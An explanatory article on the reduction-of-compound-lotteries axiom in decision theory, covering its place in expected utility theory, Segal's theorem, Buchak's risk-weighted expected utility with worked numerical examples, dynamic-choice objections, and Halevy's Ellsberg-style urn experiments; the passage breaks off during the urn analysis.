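# Reduction of compound lotteries: the axiom and its role in risk-weighted decision theory

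## What the reduction axiom says and what it does in expected utility theory

The reduction of compound lotteries is an axiom in decision theory, the study of choice among options with uncertain results. It concerns gambles that run in stages, such as a raffle whose prize is a ticket for another raffle. Under the axiom, a person should value such a gamble exactly as much as a one-stage gamble with the same final prizes and the same overall chance of each. It is one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, although many presentations of that theory never mention it.

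A simple lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. In a compound lottery, at least one prize is another lottery. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. According to expected utility theory, a rational person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

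Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, write the axiom out in a form that goes back to a 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Let the first stage yield one of $s$ lotteries, with $q_j$ the chance of getting lottery $j$, and let $p_i^{(j)}$ be the chance of outcome $i$ within that lottery. The person is then indifferent between the compound lottery and the simple lottery in which outcome $i$ has probability

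$$p_i = q_1 p_i^{(1)} + \ldots + q_s p_i^{(s)}.$$

In other words, one multiplies the chances along each path and adds up the paths that end in the same outcome.

For example, suppose a fair coin gives 10 units of utility on tails and a lottery ticket on heads. The ticket has a 0.5 chance of giving 10 units and otherwise gives 0. Tails has probability 0.5, and heads followed by a winning ticket has probability 0.25, so the gamble reduces to a 0.75 chance of 10 units, with an expected utility of 7.5. The other way to value the gamble is to fold it back, starting from the last stage. The ticket's certainty equivalent, meaning the sure outcome that the person finds exactly as good, is 5 units. Replacing the ticket with 5 units leaves an even chance of 10 or 5, which also has an expected utility of 7.5.

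The two methods agree for any numbers, because expected utility is a weighted sum and the order of multiplying and adding makes no difference to it:

$$\sum_j q_j \Big(\sum_i p_i^{(j)} u_i\Big) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j q_j p_i^{(j)}\Big) u_i.$$

Rank-dependent theories, which weight an outcome partly by its place among the possible outcomes, lose this agreement.

### Where the axiom sits in the standard theories

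John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its first well-known set of axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their axiom 3:C:b is reduction, which they included in the "algebra of combining", as Kaivanto and Kroll (2014) point out in *Alternation Bias and Reduction in St. Petersburg Gambles*. The axiom concerns a mixture of $u$ and $v$, with weight $\beta$ on $u$, that is then mixed with more $v$, with weight $\alpha$ on the first mixture. It equates the result with a single mixture of $u$ and $v$ in which $u$ has weight $\alpha\beta$. The coin and ticket are an example, with 0 for $u$, 10 for $v$ and both weights at one half. The letters stand for utilities, not tickets, so things the person finds equally good can replace each other inside a mixture without a further axiom. This substitution accounts for much of what later authors state as a separate independence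 axiom.

Someone who enjoys gambling for its own sake might prefer two draws to one, while someone who dreads it might prefer a single draw. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) collects von Neumann and Morgenstern's remarks on this possibility. The two thought that axiom 3:C:b came closer than any of their others to excluding a "utility of gambling", but found it plausible anyway, at least until economics had a more refined psychology to work with. On the last page of their book, they wrote that a specific utility of gambling could probably exist only in a system that gave up this combination rule, and that they expected the mathematics to be hard. The economist John Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, likewise read their theory as disregarding the pleasure or displeasure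 of the act of gambling.

They also wrote that nobody could formulate the concept "free of contradiction" at their level of analysis, and readers have wondered what the contradiction was. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* suggests it may have been that, if preferences are transitive, a utility of gambling leads to violations of stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance is the rule that one should prefer one gamble to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some.

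Luce and Raiffa made reduction a separate assumption, and its role is easy to see in their proof, which Denœux and Shenoy retrace. The proof starts from the best and worst outcomes on offer. A continuity assumption makes every outcome in between exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. A substitution assumption then lets the person swap each outcome of any lottery for its matching gamble, at no loss. This produces a compound lottery whose only final outcomes are the best and the worst. Reduction turns it into a simple gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $\sum_i p_i u_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ in the original lottery and $u_i$ is its utility. If a higher chance of the best outcome is always better, the person ranks lotteries by this sum, which is expected utility.

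Suppose a week at the seaside is as good as a 60 percent chance of the best outcome. A coin toss between the seaside and the worst outcome then reduces to a 30 percent chance of the best. All the averaging happens at this reduction step. Before it, the proof has a number for each outcome but no rule for combining the numbers across a lottery.

Paul Samuelson took a more relaxed view in 1952, writing in a passage quoted by Harrison and colleagues that finding the simple lottery that matches a compound one involves "only algebra, not human behavior". That is true of the calculation, but algebra can't establish whether a person is indifferent between the two lotteries. Kaivanto and Kroll cite John Hauser's 1978 judgement that reduction is perhaps the strongest assumption among the utility axioms.

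Most modern treatments follow Samuelson and do not list reduction as an axiom. The open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015) defines preferences over simple lotteries only, and assigns each compound lottery a "corresponding simple lottery" by definition. *Measure of Morality* (2025) says only that "we identify compound lotteries with their reduced forms". *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, states the independence axiom in its usual modern form, which is that a person prefers P to Q exactly when she prefers a mixture of P with any third lottery R to the same mixture of Q with R. Here a lottery is a probability distribution. A mixture of two distributions is another distribution, with no information about stages, so reduction holds without any assumption about preferences.

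In *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries*, Zimper (2008) quotes Luce's complaint from 2000 that some theorists had given up independence because real choices violate it, but still treated lotteries as random variables and so accepted reduction automatically. Others, including Luce, read the same evidence as casting doubt on reduction.

Leonard Savage's 1954 system has no compound lotteries. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe its parts as states of the world, consequences, and acts, which assign a consequence to every state. For example, a bet on a horse race is an act, and the states are the possible winners. Savage's axioms make it possible to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, so the probabilities don't have to be given in advance.

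A two-stage procedure becomes a single act on a finer set of states. The coin and the ticket need four states, one for each combination of heads or tails with a winning or losing ticket. The act pays 0 if the coin lands heads and the ticket loses, and 10 in the other three states. This description omits the fact that the coin falls first. One draw from an urn with three winning balls and one losing ball is a different act with the same probabilities, and the reduction axiom becomes the claim that the two acts are equally good. Denœux and Shenoy adopt that claim as a natural assumption. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (2016) proves it for acts with finitely many outcomes in a Savage-type theory. Timing does not matter either. Pawitan and Lee note that the theory applies unchanged to bets on a race that is already over, provided the bettor does not know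 the result.

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann reintroduced objective lotteries. In their framework, an act assigns to each state a lottery with known chances, as if the winner of a horse race determined which roulette wheel to spin. The extra stage made the proofs much simpler than Savage's. It also required an assumption closely related to reduction, that the person does not care whether the wheel spins before or after the race.

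### Segal's theorem

In *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, the economist Uzi Segal (1990) separated reduction from compound independence, which is usually assumed alongside it. Under compound independence, a person who swaps one ticket in a compound lottery for a ticket she prefers, leaving everything else unchanged, prefers the resulting lottery. This justifies folding back, since a ticket and its certainty equivalent are then interchangeable. Compound independence does not determine how she values the compound lottery as a whole, and in particular it does not require her to multiply probabilities.

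Given transitivity, compound independence and reduction together imply the independence axiom. Suppose she prefers the simple lottery X to the simple lottery Y. By compound independence, she prefers a compound lottery that gives a ticket for X with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise a ticket for Z, to the same compound lottery with Y in place of X. By reduction, she is indifferent between each compound lottery and the simple lottery with the same final chances. By transitivity, she therefore prefers the simple mixture of X and Z to the simple mixture of Y and Z, as the independence axiom requires. Harrison and colleagues call this axiom mixture independence to distinguish it from compound independence. If her ranking is also complete and continuous, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that she is an expected utility maximiser.

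Neither reduction nor compound independence by itself restricts how a person ranks simple lotteries. Any continuous ranking that places more above less can be extended to compound lotteries in a way that satisfies either axiom. To satisfy reduction, we multiply out the probabilities and rank the compound lottery where the resulting simple lottery falls. To satisfy compound independence, we replace each lottery offered as a prize with its certainty equivalent under the same ranking, then rank the compound lottery where the remaining simple lottery falls. Both methods leave the ranking of simple lotteries unchanged, so we can't tell from choices among simple lotteries which of the two axioms a person accepts.

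A variant of Maurice Allais's paradox illustrates this. Lottery A gives an 80 percent chance of 4,000 dollars, and lottery B gives 3,000 for sure. Lottery C gives a 20 percent chance of 4,000, and lottery D gives a 25 percent chance of 3,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between A and B and between C and D, with the amounts in Israeli pounds; 82 percent chose B over A, and 83 percent chose C over D. Making both choices violates independence, because C is a 25 percent chance of A, D is a 25 percent chance of B, and both give nothing otherwise.

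Now offer such a person a compound lottery: a 25 percent chance of a ticket, and she must say in advance whether it will be a ticket for A or for B. If she reduces, she is looking at C and D, so she picks the ticket for A, although she likes B better than A. That breaks compound independence. If she keeps to compound independence she picks the ticket for B, and then she cannot be indifferent between each compound lottery and its reduced form, because she likes C better than D. She has to give up one axiom or the other, and nothing in her four original choices says which. Safra and Segal (2021), in *Large Compound Lotteries*, confirm that the clash is general: outside expected utility, the rankings that the two methods produce always disagree somewhere. (They also find that, under some conditions, the disagreement over almost any given pair of compound lotteries disappears once both lotteries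 repeat enough times.)

Zimper makes the same point using stochastic dominance, which hardly anyone rejects as a standard of rationality. If reduction holds at every level of compounding, then respecting dominance among compound lotteries is equivalent to satisfying independence. This form of dominance ranks lottery tickets as well as final prizes, so it is close to compound independence. Still, a person who finds dominance obvious but independence doubtful has reason to examine reduction closely. Expected utility theory also does not need reduction in full strength. Segal derives expected utility without it, using strictly weaker conditions on dominance between two-stage lotteries.

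### Does it matter when the uncertainty ends?

Defenders of the axiom argue that a gamble leaves a person with exactly one of its final outcomes. If those outcomes are all she cares about, she has no reason to prefer one of two gambles that give her the same chance of each outcome, even if one involves more steps. Experiments show that people often fail to reduce compound lotteries, but a defender can treat that as an error, like a mistake in arithmetic.

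The argument ignores when the person learns the outcome, which can differ between two gambles with identical final chances. If she can use the news to plan a move or turn down a loan, then learning it early has practical value, and a full description of her options would include those plans. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978), David Kreps and Evan Porteus also allowed for a preference for early or late resolution for its own sake. *Pure Risk* (2026), which adapts their two-stage framework, notes that independence holds at each stage. The person need not, however, multiply probabilities across stages.

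Roughly, the person computes expected utility in the usual way at the second stage. A second function then converts that expected utility into a value for the first stage, and she averages again. Suppose the function leaves 0 and 10 as they are and turns 5 into 4 and 7.5 into 6.5. A 0.75 chance of 10 that resolves entirely at the first stage is worth 7.5. The coin and ticket, half resolved at the first stage, are worth half of 10 plus half of 4, which is 7. If all the uncertainty resolves at the second stage, the value is 6.5. The final chances are the same in all three cases, but this person prefers to know early. A function that curves the other way would describe someone who prefers to wait. She maximises expected utility at each stage taken alone, so she can violate reduction without showing anything like Allais's paradox.

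*A challenge to the compound lottery axiom* similarly argues for a richer model whenever the parts of a gamble resolve at different times or involve essentially different kinds of uncertainty.

A defender of reduction can answer that all this belongs in the description of the outcomes. If winning after a month of worry is described as a different outcome from winning today, the two gambles no longer have the same outcomes and the axiom does not apply to them. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) makes the corresponding argument for the independence axiom. Allais's choices violate independence if an outcome is only what the person receives, but they are consistent with it if an outcome also includes what she would have received from the option she turned down. A modest allowance for regret is then enough to produce those choices.

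This answer is fair when the person actually lives through the wait. But if theorists can describe outcomes however they like, they can reconcile any axiom with any pattern of choice, and the axiom then rules out nothing. The proofs also need to combine outcomes freely in gambles, and "winning, having found out on Monday" cannot be a prize in a gamble that resolves on Friday. Reduction is easiest to defend when the stages follow each other quickly and there is nothing to do or feel in between, as when a coin toss is followed at once by a draw from an urn. It is harder to defend when a medical test is followed a month later by an operation, unless the outcome descriptions include much more detail.

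### Preferences that almost satisfy reduction

Real preferences will not satisfy any axiom exactly, so it matters how much difference a small violation makes. Chambers and Echenique (2026) address this with a theorem in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. Each lottery's score is the chance of the best prize in the gamble between the best and worst prizes that the person finds equally good. If one lottery scores 0.4 and another 0.8, an expected utility maximiser gives an even mixture of the two a score of 0.6. Chambers and Echenique assume only that every mixture's score differs by less than $\varepsilon$ from the weighted average of the scores of the lotteries in it.

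They prove that some expected utility function then matches the person's scores exactly on sure outcomes and differs from her score for any lottery with $n$ possible outcomes by less than $(n-1)\varepsilon$. With a margin of 0.02 and three outcomes, the gap is below 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a partial converse, if the two functions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other everywhere, the person satisfies the condition with a margin of $4\varepsilon$. They also relax the independence axiom in a similar way and get a looser bound, $9\varepsilon$ for three prizes.

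To give a sense of scale, they apply a standard rank-dependent model to the four lotteries above, using parameters that earlier researchers estimated from people's choices. The model reproduces the paradox, but it ranks D above C if the chance of winning in D is raised from 25 to 27 percent. An adjustment of 0.02 is therefore enough to restore independence for these four lotteries, though the model may depart further from independence for other lotteries.

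The condition in the theorem is called reduction, but it is stronger than Segal's axiom. It starts from lotteries already mixed into a single stage, and it also lets a gamble between the best and worst outcomes replace any lottery the person finds equally good, which is a form of substitution. Someone who reduces every compound lottery correctly, but whose ranking of simple lotteries is far from expected utility, satisfies Segal's axiom exactly and can violate Chambers and Echenique's condition by a wide margin.

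## Risk-weighted expected utility and the choice between reducing and folding back

Risk-weighted expected utility is a theory for people who reduce compound lotteries but do not rank simple lotteries by expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak set it out most fully as an account of rational choice in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In her view, two people can agree on how good and how likely every outcome is and still rationally choose different gambles, because one of them cares more about what happens if things go badly.

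### The formula

Expected utility is usually a sum over outcomes, but one can reach the same number by climbing from the worst outcome to the best. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least. Then add each step up to the next outcome, multiplied by the probability of getting that far or further. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, keeps the steps and changes the multipliers. If $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the outcomes from worst to best, and $P_i$ is the probability of getting $x_i$ or better, the gamble is worth

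$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

The risk function $r$ never decreases, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the result is expected utility. If $r$ is convex, the weight the person gives a benefit falls proportionally faster than its probability, so worse outcomes count for more.

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of someone choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of utility 1, a 0.5 chance of 4, a 0.29 chance of 6 and a 0.01 chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just above the stable job. With $r(p) = p^2$ it is worth

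$$1 + 0.8^2 \times 3 + 0.3^2 \times 2 + 0.01^2 \times 1 \approx 3.10,$$

so the cautious person takes the stable job. There is a simple way to read this particular risk function: a gamble's value is the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result. An even chance of 10 or 0 is worth 2.5, for instance, because both plays win only a quarter of the time.

The formula comes from economics. In 1982 John Quiggin published a theory of "anticipated utility", the first of the rank-dependent theories that Buchak builds on, and hers has the same mathematical form. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak lets them be the person's own degrees of belief. She also proves that preferences satisfying certain axioms, weaker than those of expected utility theory, determine a person's probabilities, risk function and (up to a choice of scale) utilities. The main difference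 is in purpose, since most economists offered such theories to describe how people choose, not to say how they ought to.

### Buchak's case for the theory

Buchak imagines two people who would both rather have 50 dollars than a coin toss that pays 100 dollars or nothing. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second 50 dollars as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something than risk ending up with nothing. An expected utility theorist has to explain both choices with a utility function that flattens as the amount of money grows.

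This explanation is wrong for Bob, and it leads to wrong predictions at higher stakes. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about expected utility maximisers whose utility functions never curve upward. If such a person would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110 at any level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum at all, though hardly anyone is that cautious.

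Allais's original paradox needs only two choices. Many people prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million dollars to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. Many of the same people prefer 1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of 1 million, a 10 percent chance of 5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. To see how the risk function helps, give the three prizes utilities of 0, 5 and 10 and let $r(p) = p^2$:

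| Gamble | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 5 million | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 1 million for sure | 5.00 | 5.000 |
| 89% chance of 1 million, 10% chance of 5 million | 5.45 | 4.951 |

In both choices, the safer option reduces the chance of getting nothing by one percentage point. Raising the chance of winning from 10 to 11 percent adds 0.0021 to the decision weight, while raising it from 99 to 100 percent adds 0.0199. Buchak shows that the theory can accommodate both preferences only if the second increase is larger than the first, as it is for any strictly convex $r$.

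The fact that people choose this way doesn't show that it is rational. Buchak's argument that it is rational starts from the idea that decision theory is about taking suitable means to one's ends. A person's utilities represent what she wants and her probabilities represent what she believes, but neither settles how willing she should be to give up a guaranteed modest result for a chance of something much better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to go by average utility. Buchak thinks that rationality leaves this open, just as it leaves open what to want. Rationality does impose some limits. Because $r$ never decreases, a better chance of a good outcome can't make a gamble worse, and if $r$ always increases, the person's preferences respect stochastic dominance.

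A defender of expected utility can agree that the question needs an answer and still hold that only one answer is correct. Richard Pettigrew argues for this view, and Buchak illustrates his argument in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* with two bets on a coin, one on heads and one on tails, each paying 100 units or nothing. A person with $r(p) = p^2$ values each bet at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so her squared errors add up to 6,250. An expected utility maximiser, who values each bet at 50, has a total of 5,000. Buchak replies that the value of a gamble is a judgement of how well it serves the person's aims, and need not be a forecast of its result. She concedes that one can then no longer think of the person as simply trying to estimate accurately what her options will bring.

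### Why the theory keeps reduction

Buchak applies the risk-weighted expected utility formula to whole acts in Savage's sense. The formula uses the total probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, regardless of the order in which the uncertainty resolves, so the theory keeps reduction. Since the theory departs from expected utility, it must therefore give up compound independence, by Segal's theorem. One could instead apply the same formula one stage at a time, as Segal does in his account of the Ellsberg paradox.

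In the coin and ticket example, tails pays 10 and heads gives a ticket with an even chance of 10 or 0. With $r(p) = p^2$, the reduced lottery, a 0.75 chance of 10, is worth $0.75^2 \times 10 = 5.625$. Folding back starts with the ticket, which on its own is worth $0.5^2 \times 10 = 2.5$. Replacing it with a sure 2.5 leaves an even chance of 10 or 2.5, which is worth $2.5 + 0.5^2 \times 7.5 = 4.375$. Someone who reduces is thus indifferent between the ticket and a sure 2.5 on their own, but within the larger lottery would give up 1.25 units to keep the ticket rather than have the sure 2.5.

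Within the larger lottery, the ticket is as good as a sure 4.17. Tails already gives a one-half chance of 10, and the ticket raises that chance to three quarters. This person values that increase more than an increase from zero to one half. The philosopher R. A. Briggs considers such shifts in value a practical drawback of the theory because they make it hard to break a large decision into parts and value each separately.

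Buchak answers that some ways of dividing a decision still work. The ticket is as good as 4.17 whether tails pays 10 or 20, because in both cases tails pays at least as much as the ticket can. This does not help once the coin has landed heads, because there is then no tails prize and the ticket is worth 2.5 again.

The two methods sometimes agree. Suppose tails pays nothing, so that the person wins 10 only if the coin lands heads and the ticket wins. Reducing gives a 0.25 chance of 10, and folding back gives an even chance of 2.5 or nothing. Both are worth 0.625. The values match because squaring a product is the same as multiplying the squares, so with $r(p) = p^2$ the two methods agree on every chain of all-or-nothing stages. This risk function reproduces Allais's original paradox. For the same reason that the methods agree, however, it can't reproduce the variant with 3,000 and 4,000 dollars,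 in which both risky lotteries are a quarter chance of a simpler one, and which requires a risk function of a different shape.

### Keeping to a plan

Now suppose the person can exchange the ticket for a sure 4 if the coin lands heads. Before the toss, the plan to keep the ticket is worth 5.625. The plan to exchange it gives an even chance of 10 or 4, worth $4 + 0.5^2 \times 6 = 5.5$, so she plans to keep it. If the coin then lands heads, the ticket is worth only 2.5 to her and she prefers to exchange it, even though she had allowed for heads when she made her plan.

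A naive agent ignores the conflict. She plans to keep the ticket but exchanges it when the time comes. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out, so she keeps the ticket even after heads. A sophisticated agent predicts that she will make the exchange and plans accordingly, so she values her situation at 5.5.

If someone offers to withdraw the exchange for a fee of 0.1 units, payable before the toss, the sophisticated agent accepts, because paying the fee and keeping the ticket is worth 5.525, which is more than 5.5. But she could have declined to pay and kept the ticket anyway, which would have left her 0.1 units better off however the coin and the ticket turned out. In this sense she follows a dominated strategy, and Briggs objects that risk-weighted expected utility theory permits this.

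Briggs's own example combines Allais's gambles with a free piece of information. With the utilities in the table, it could run as follows. The person prefers the sure million to the gamble with a 1 percent chance of nothing. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the draw is among the 11 numbers out of 100 on which the two options differ, and adds a small bonus for listening. If the draw is among them, she will face a choice between 1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of 5 million. She values that chance at about 8.3 and the million at 5, so she will switch to the gamble. She foresees this, so she turns down both the information and the bonus. If she had listened and then stayed with the million, she would have had the million and the bonus for certain.

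Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy that is dominated by another available one, so she concedes that the naive agent is irrational. The resolute agent never chooses a dominated strategy. Buchak and Briggs disagree about the sophisticated agent because they mean different things by "available". For Briggs, a strategy is available if the agent can perform each of its steps when the time comes. Buchak replies that sophisticated choice makes sense only if we think of a person as a series of selves, each of whom decides for herself and can only predict what the later ones will do. No self can then ever choose the whole strategy "decline to pay, and keep the ticket". The earlier and later selves are like two players in a game who each act sensibly but reach a result that both would have liked to avoid. If we instead think of the person as a single agent over time, she can choose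 the whole plan, but then she should be resolute.

This reply removes the inconsistency but leaves each kind of agent with a problem. The resolute agent refuses 4 for something she now values at 2.5, to stick to a plan whose appeal depended on a tails result that can no longer occur. The sophisticated agent pays to lose an option and turns down free information. Buchak concedes part of this by granting that anyone who accepts her theory cannot hold both that agents should be sophisticated and that rationality governs a person's choices taken together over time.

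An agent who applies the same formula but folds back has no such conflict. She values keeping the ticket at 4.375 and exchanging it at 5.5, so she favours the exchange both before and after the toss. But she would give up as much as 1.25 units to have the coin and ticket replaced by a single draw with the same chances of 10 and 0.

### Does risk aversion disappear in the long run?

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that resolute choice protects the theory from Briggs's argument but also removes most of the reason for adopting the theory. Her example comes from Samuelson, who offered a colleague an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets together. Suppose he values money linearly and has the risk function $r(p) = p^2$. A single bet is then worth $-100 + 0.5^2 \times 300 = -25$ dollars, and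 two together are worth $-12.50$. Three are worth about 9 dollars, and a hundred are worth more than 4,000, compared with an expected gain of 5,000. As the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches the expected gain of a single bet.

The theory makes sense of both of the colleague's answers, but people face small risks all the time, when they choose a lunch, a train or an investment. Many decision theorists hold that it is rational to consider a choice in isolation only if one would choose the same way after taking everything relevant into account. For a resolute agent, the other risks in her life are relevant. If she makes one plan for all of them, she will accept nearly every small bet with a positive expected gain, much as an expected utility maximiser who values money linearly would. The theory was supposed to vindicate everyday caution about such bets, but it then implies that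 this caution is a mistake.

Buchak could allow people to plan over whatever period they like. Thoma replies that the same risk function would then be compatible with accepting all, some or none of the bets, so it would offer little guidance and would no longer describe a stable trait such as prudence.

The argument depends on reduction. Samuelson's colleague likes the series of a hundred bets because he looks at the final distribution of winnings, in which the risks cancel out and a loss is very unlikely. If he folded back, he would value the last bet at $-25$ whatever had happened before, then the one before it at $-25$ as well, and the whole series at $-2,500$.

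Thoma speculated that the same would hold for a mixture of different bets, and Wilkinson proves a version of this in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* Suppose one option has a higher expected value than another, and the same series of further risky choices follows either of them. If the risk function is continuous and the series is long enough, the risk-weighted theory also ranks the first option higher.

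Wilkinson nevertheless thinks that risk aversion survives, because the theorem leaves out many cases. It does not cover options with equal expected value, such as a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0, and a cautious agent prefers the sure 1 however often she faces the choice. The theorem also does not specify how long the series must be, and lives are finite. For any fixed number of later choices, the disagreement persists if the risk function is extreme enough or the stakes are high enough. If agents are sophisticated instead of resolute, the disagreement also returns towards the end of life, when few choices remain.

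One of Wilkinson's examples is stronger than the paper suggests. A donor can cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1 percent chance of curing 101. Wilkinson reports that with $r(p) = p^2$ the gamble becomes the better policy after only 11 repetitions, but this seems to be a mistake. Eleven plays of the gamble are worth about 1.1 cures, which is better than one sure cure but far worse than the eleven the donor would get by choosing the sure option each time. Since the gamble's expected advantage is only 1 percent, a donor who faced no other risks would have to repeat the choice more than 300,000 times before the gamble became the better policy.

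Thoma's conclusion is about small stakes. Wilkinson's main reply is that risk-weighted expected utility can be a real alternative to expected utility even if the two differ only on the largest and most important decisions, such as whether to start a war. The theory's everyday examples are harder to defend. Wilkinson suggests that a more extreme risk function can still justify caution in them, but someone who remains cautious over thousands of small bets will be extraordinarily cautious about a single large one. Rabin raised a similar problem for expected utility.

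### Tossing a coin between equally good options

Even in a single choice, the theory has a consequence that some philosophers reject. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend an axiom called betweenness: if a person is indifferent between two options, she should also be indifferent to choosing between them at random. With $r(p) = p^2$, a sure 2.5 and an even chance of 10 or 0 are equally good. A coin toss between them reduces to a 0.25 chance of 10, a 0.5 chance of 2.5 and a 0.25 chance of 0, which is worth

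$$0.75^2 \times 2.5 + 0.25^2 \times 7.5 = 1.875.$$

She would therefore give up as much as 0.625 units to avoid tossing a coin to decide between two options she likes equally. If she folds back, each side of the coin is worth 2.5, so the toss is also worth 2.5 and she is no longer averse to it. The theory still violates betweenness for simple lotteries, because a single draw with the same three outcomes and probabilities is still worth 1.875.

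A defender of Buchak can say that the toss changes the overall spread of results, and that her theory is meant for people who care about the spread. This reply is consistent, but it is less appealing here than in Allais's case, where the person gives up a certainty. In this case, every possible result of the toss is an option that the person already considers good enough.

Williamson and Bottomley also object that both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory make risk matter in the same way whether a person is gambling with loose change or with millions. They propose weighted-linear utility theory instead, and give it a new interpretation as a standard of rationality. In the usual form of that theory, each outcome has a weight $w$ that depends on the outcome itself and not on its rank, and a lottery is worth

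$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, w(x_i)\, u(x_i)}{\sum_i p_i\, w(x_i)}.$$

A person is cautious if low outcomes have larger weights. Suppose that 0 and 2.5 have weight 3 and 10 has weight 1. An even chance of 10 or 0 is worth $5 / 2 = 2.5$, as before, but a coin toss between that gamble and a sure 2.5 is now also worth 2.5 when reduced. This holds in general because mixing two lotteries with the same ratio leaves the ratio unchanged.

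Reducing and folding back still conflict under the new theory. With the same weights, the coin and ticket are worth 5 when reduced and 4.375 when folded back. Betweenness is weaker than independence, so a person who satisfies betweenness may still have to choose between reduction and compound independence.

### Infinite weights

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, changes a different part of Buchak's theory, the range of the decision weights, which in her version run from 0 to 1. Easwaran shows that any other finite range yields the same preferences, but that an infinite range allows new ones. One example is $r(p) = -\log(1 - p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A person with this risk function always prefers the gamble with the better worst outcome. If the worst outcomes are equal, she compares the rest in the ordinary risk-weighted way.

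Buchak's framework can represent someone who considers only the worst outcome by setting $r$ to 0 for every probability below 1. Such a person violates stochastic dominance, because she is indifferent between a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance of a prize when the alternative to the prize is the same. Easwaran's version gives priority to the worst outcome without violating stochastic dominance in this way.

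Easwaran represents a gamble as a list of utilities with their final probabilities, so reduction holds by construction, as it does for Buchak. Compound independence still fails. In one example, a coin toss pays nothing on tails and on heads offers a choice between a sure 4 and the ticket for 10 or 0. Before the toss, both plans have a worst outcome of 0. With Easwaran's logarithmic function, the plan to take the ticket is worth about 2.88 and the plan to take the sure 4 about 2.77, so the ticket is preferred. After heads, the sure 4 is preferred because its worst outcome is better, however large the ticket's prize.

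## Whether people reduce compound lotteries

Many of the experiments on reduction grew out of a puzzle about unknown probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person picks a colour and wins a prize if a ball of that colour is drawn. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the known urn. No subjective probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think the unknown urn's chance of red is below one half. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she must think the unknown urn's chance of black is below one half, but the two chances have to add up to 1. This is the Ellsberg paradox, and the preference for known over unknown chances is called ambiguity aversion.

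Segal proposed in 1987 that an ambiguity-averse person sees the urn with an unknown mix of balls as a compound lottery, in which the first stage sets the mix and the second draws a ball. If she reduced this lottery, any symmetric belief about the mix would give her an even chance of winning, and she would find this urn as good as the known one. Segal supposed that she instead folds the lottery back, using rank-dependent weights at each stage. On this account, ambiguity aversion requires no special attitude to unknown probabilities, and she should also dislike some two-stage lotteries whose probabilities she knows exactly.

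### Halevy's four urns

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested this idea with four urns of ten balls each. Urn 1 held five red and five black balls, and urn 2 held an unknown mix. A randomly drawn ticket, numbered from 0 to 10, set the number of red balls in urn 3. Urn 4 was equally likely to be all red or all black. Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give an overall one-half chance of winning, so someone who reduces compound lotteries values them equally.

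To see what Segal's model implies, let the prize have utility 1 and let $r(p) = p^2$. Urn 1 is worth $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Urn 4 is also worth 0.25, because the only risk is in the first stage. In urn 3, suppose the person bets on red. A ticket with the number $k$ gives her a $k/10$ chance of winning, which is worth $(k/10)^2$, and the chance of a ticket numbered $k$ or higher is $(11-k)/11$. Folding back gives

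$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \left(\frac{11-k}{11}\right)^2 \left[\left(\frac{k}{10}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{k-1}{10}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.168.$$

Urn 3 is worth less because she marks it down for risk twice, once for the ticket and once for the ball.

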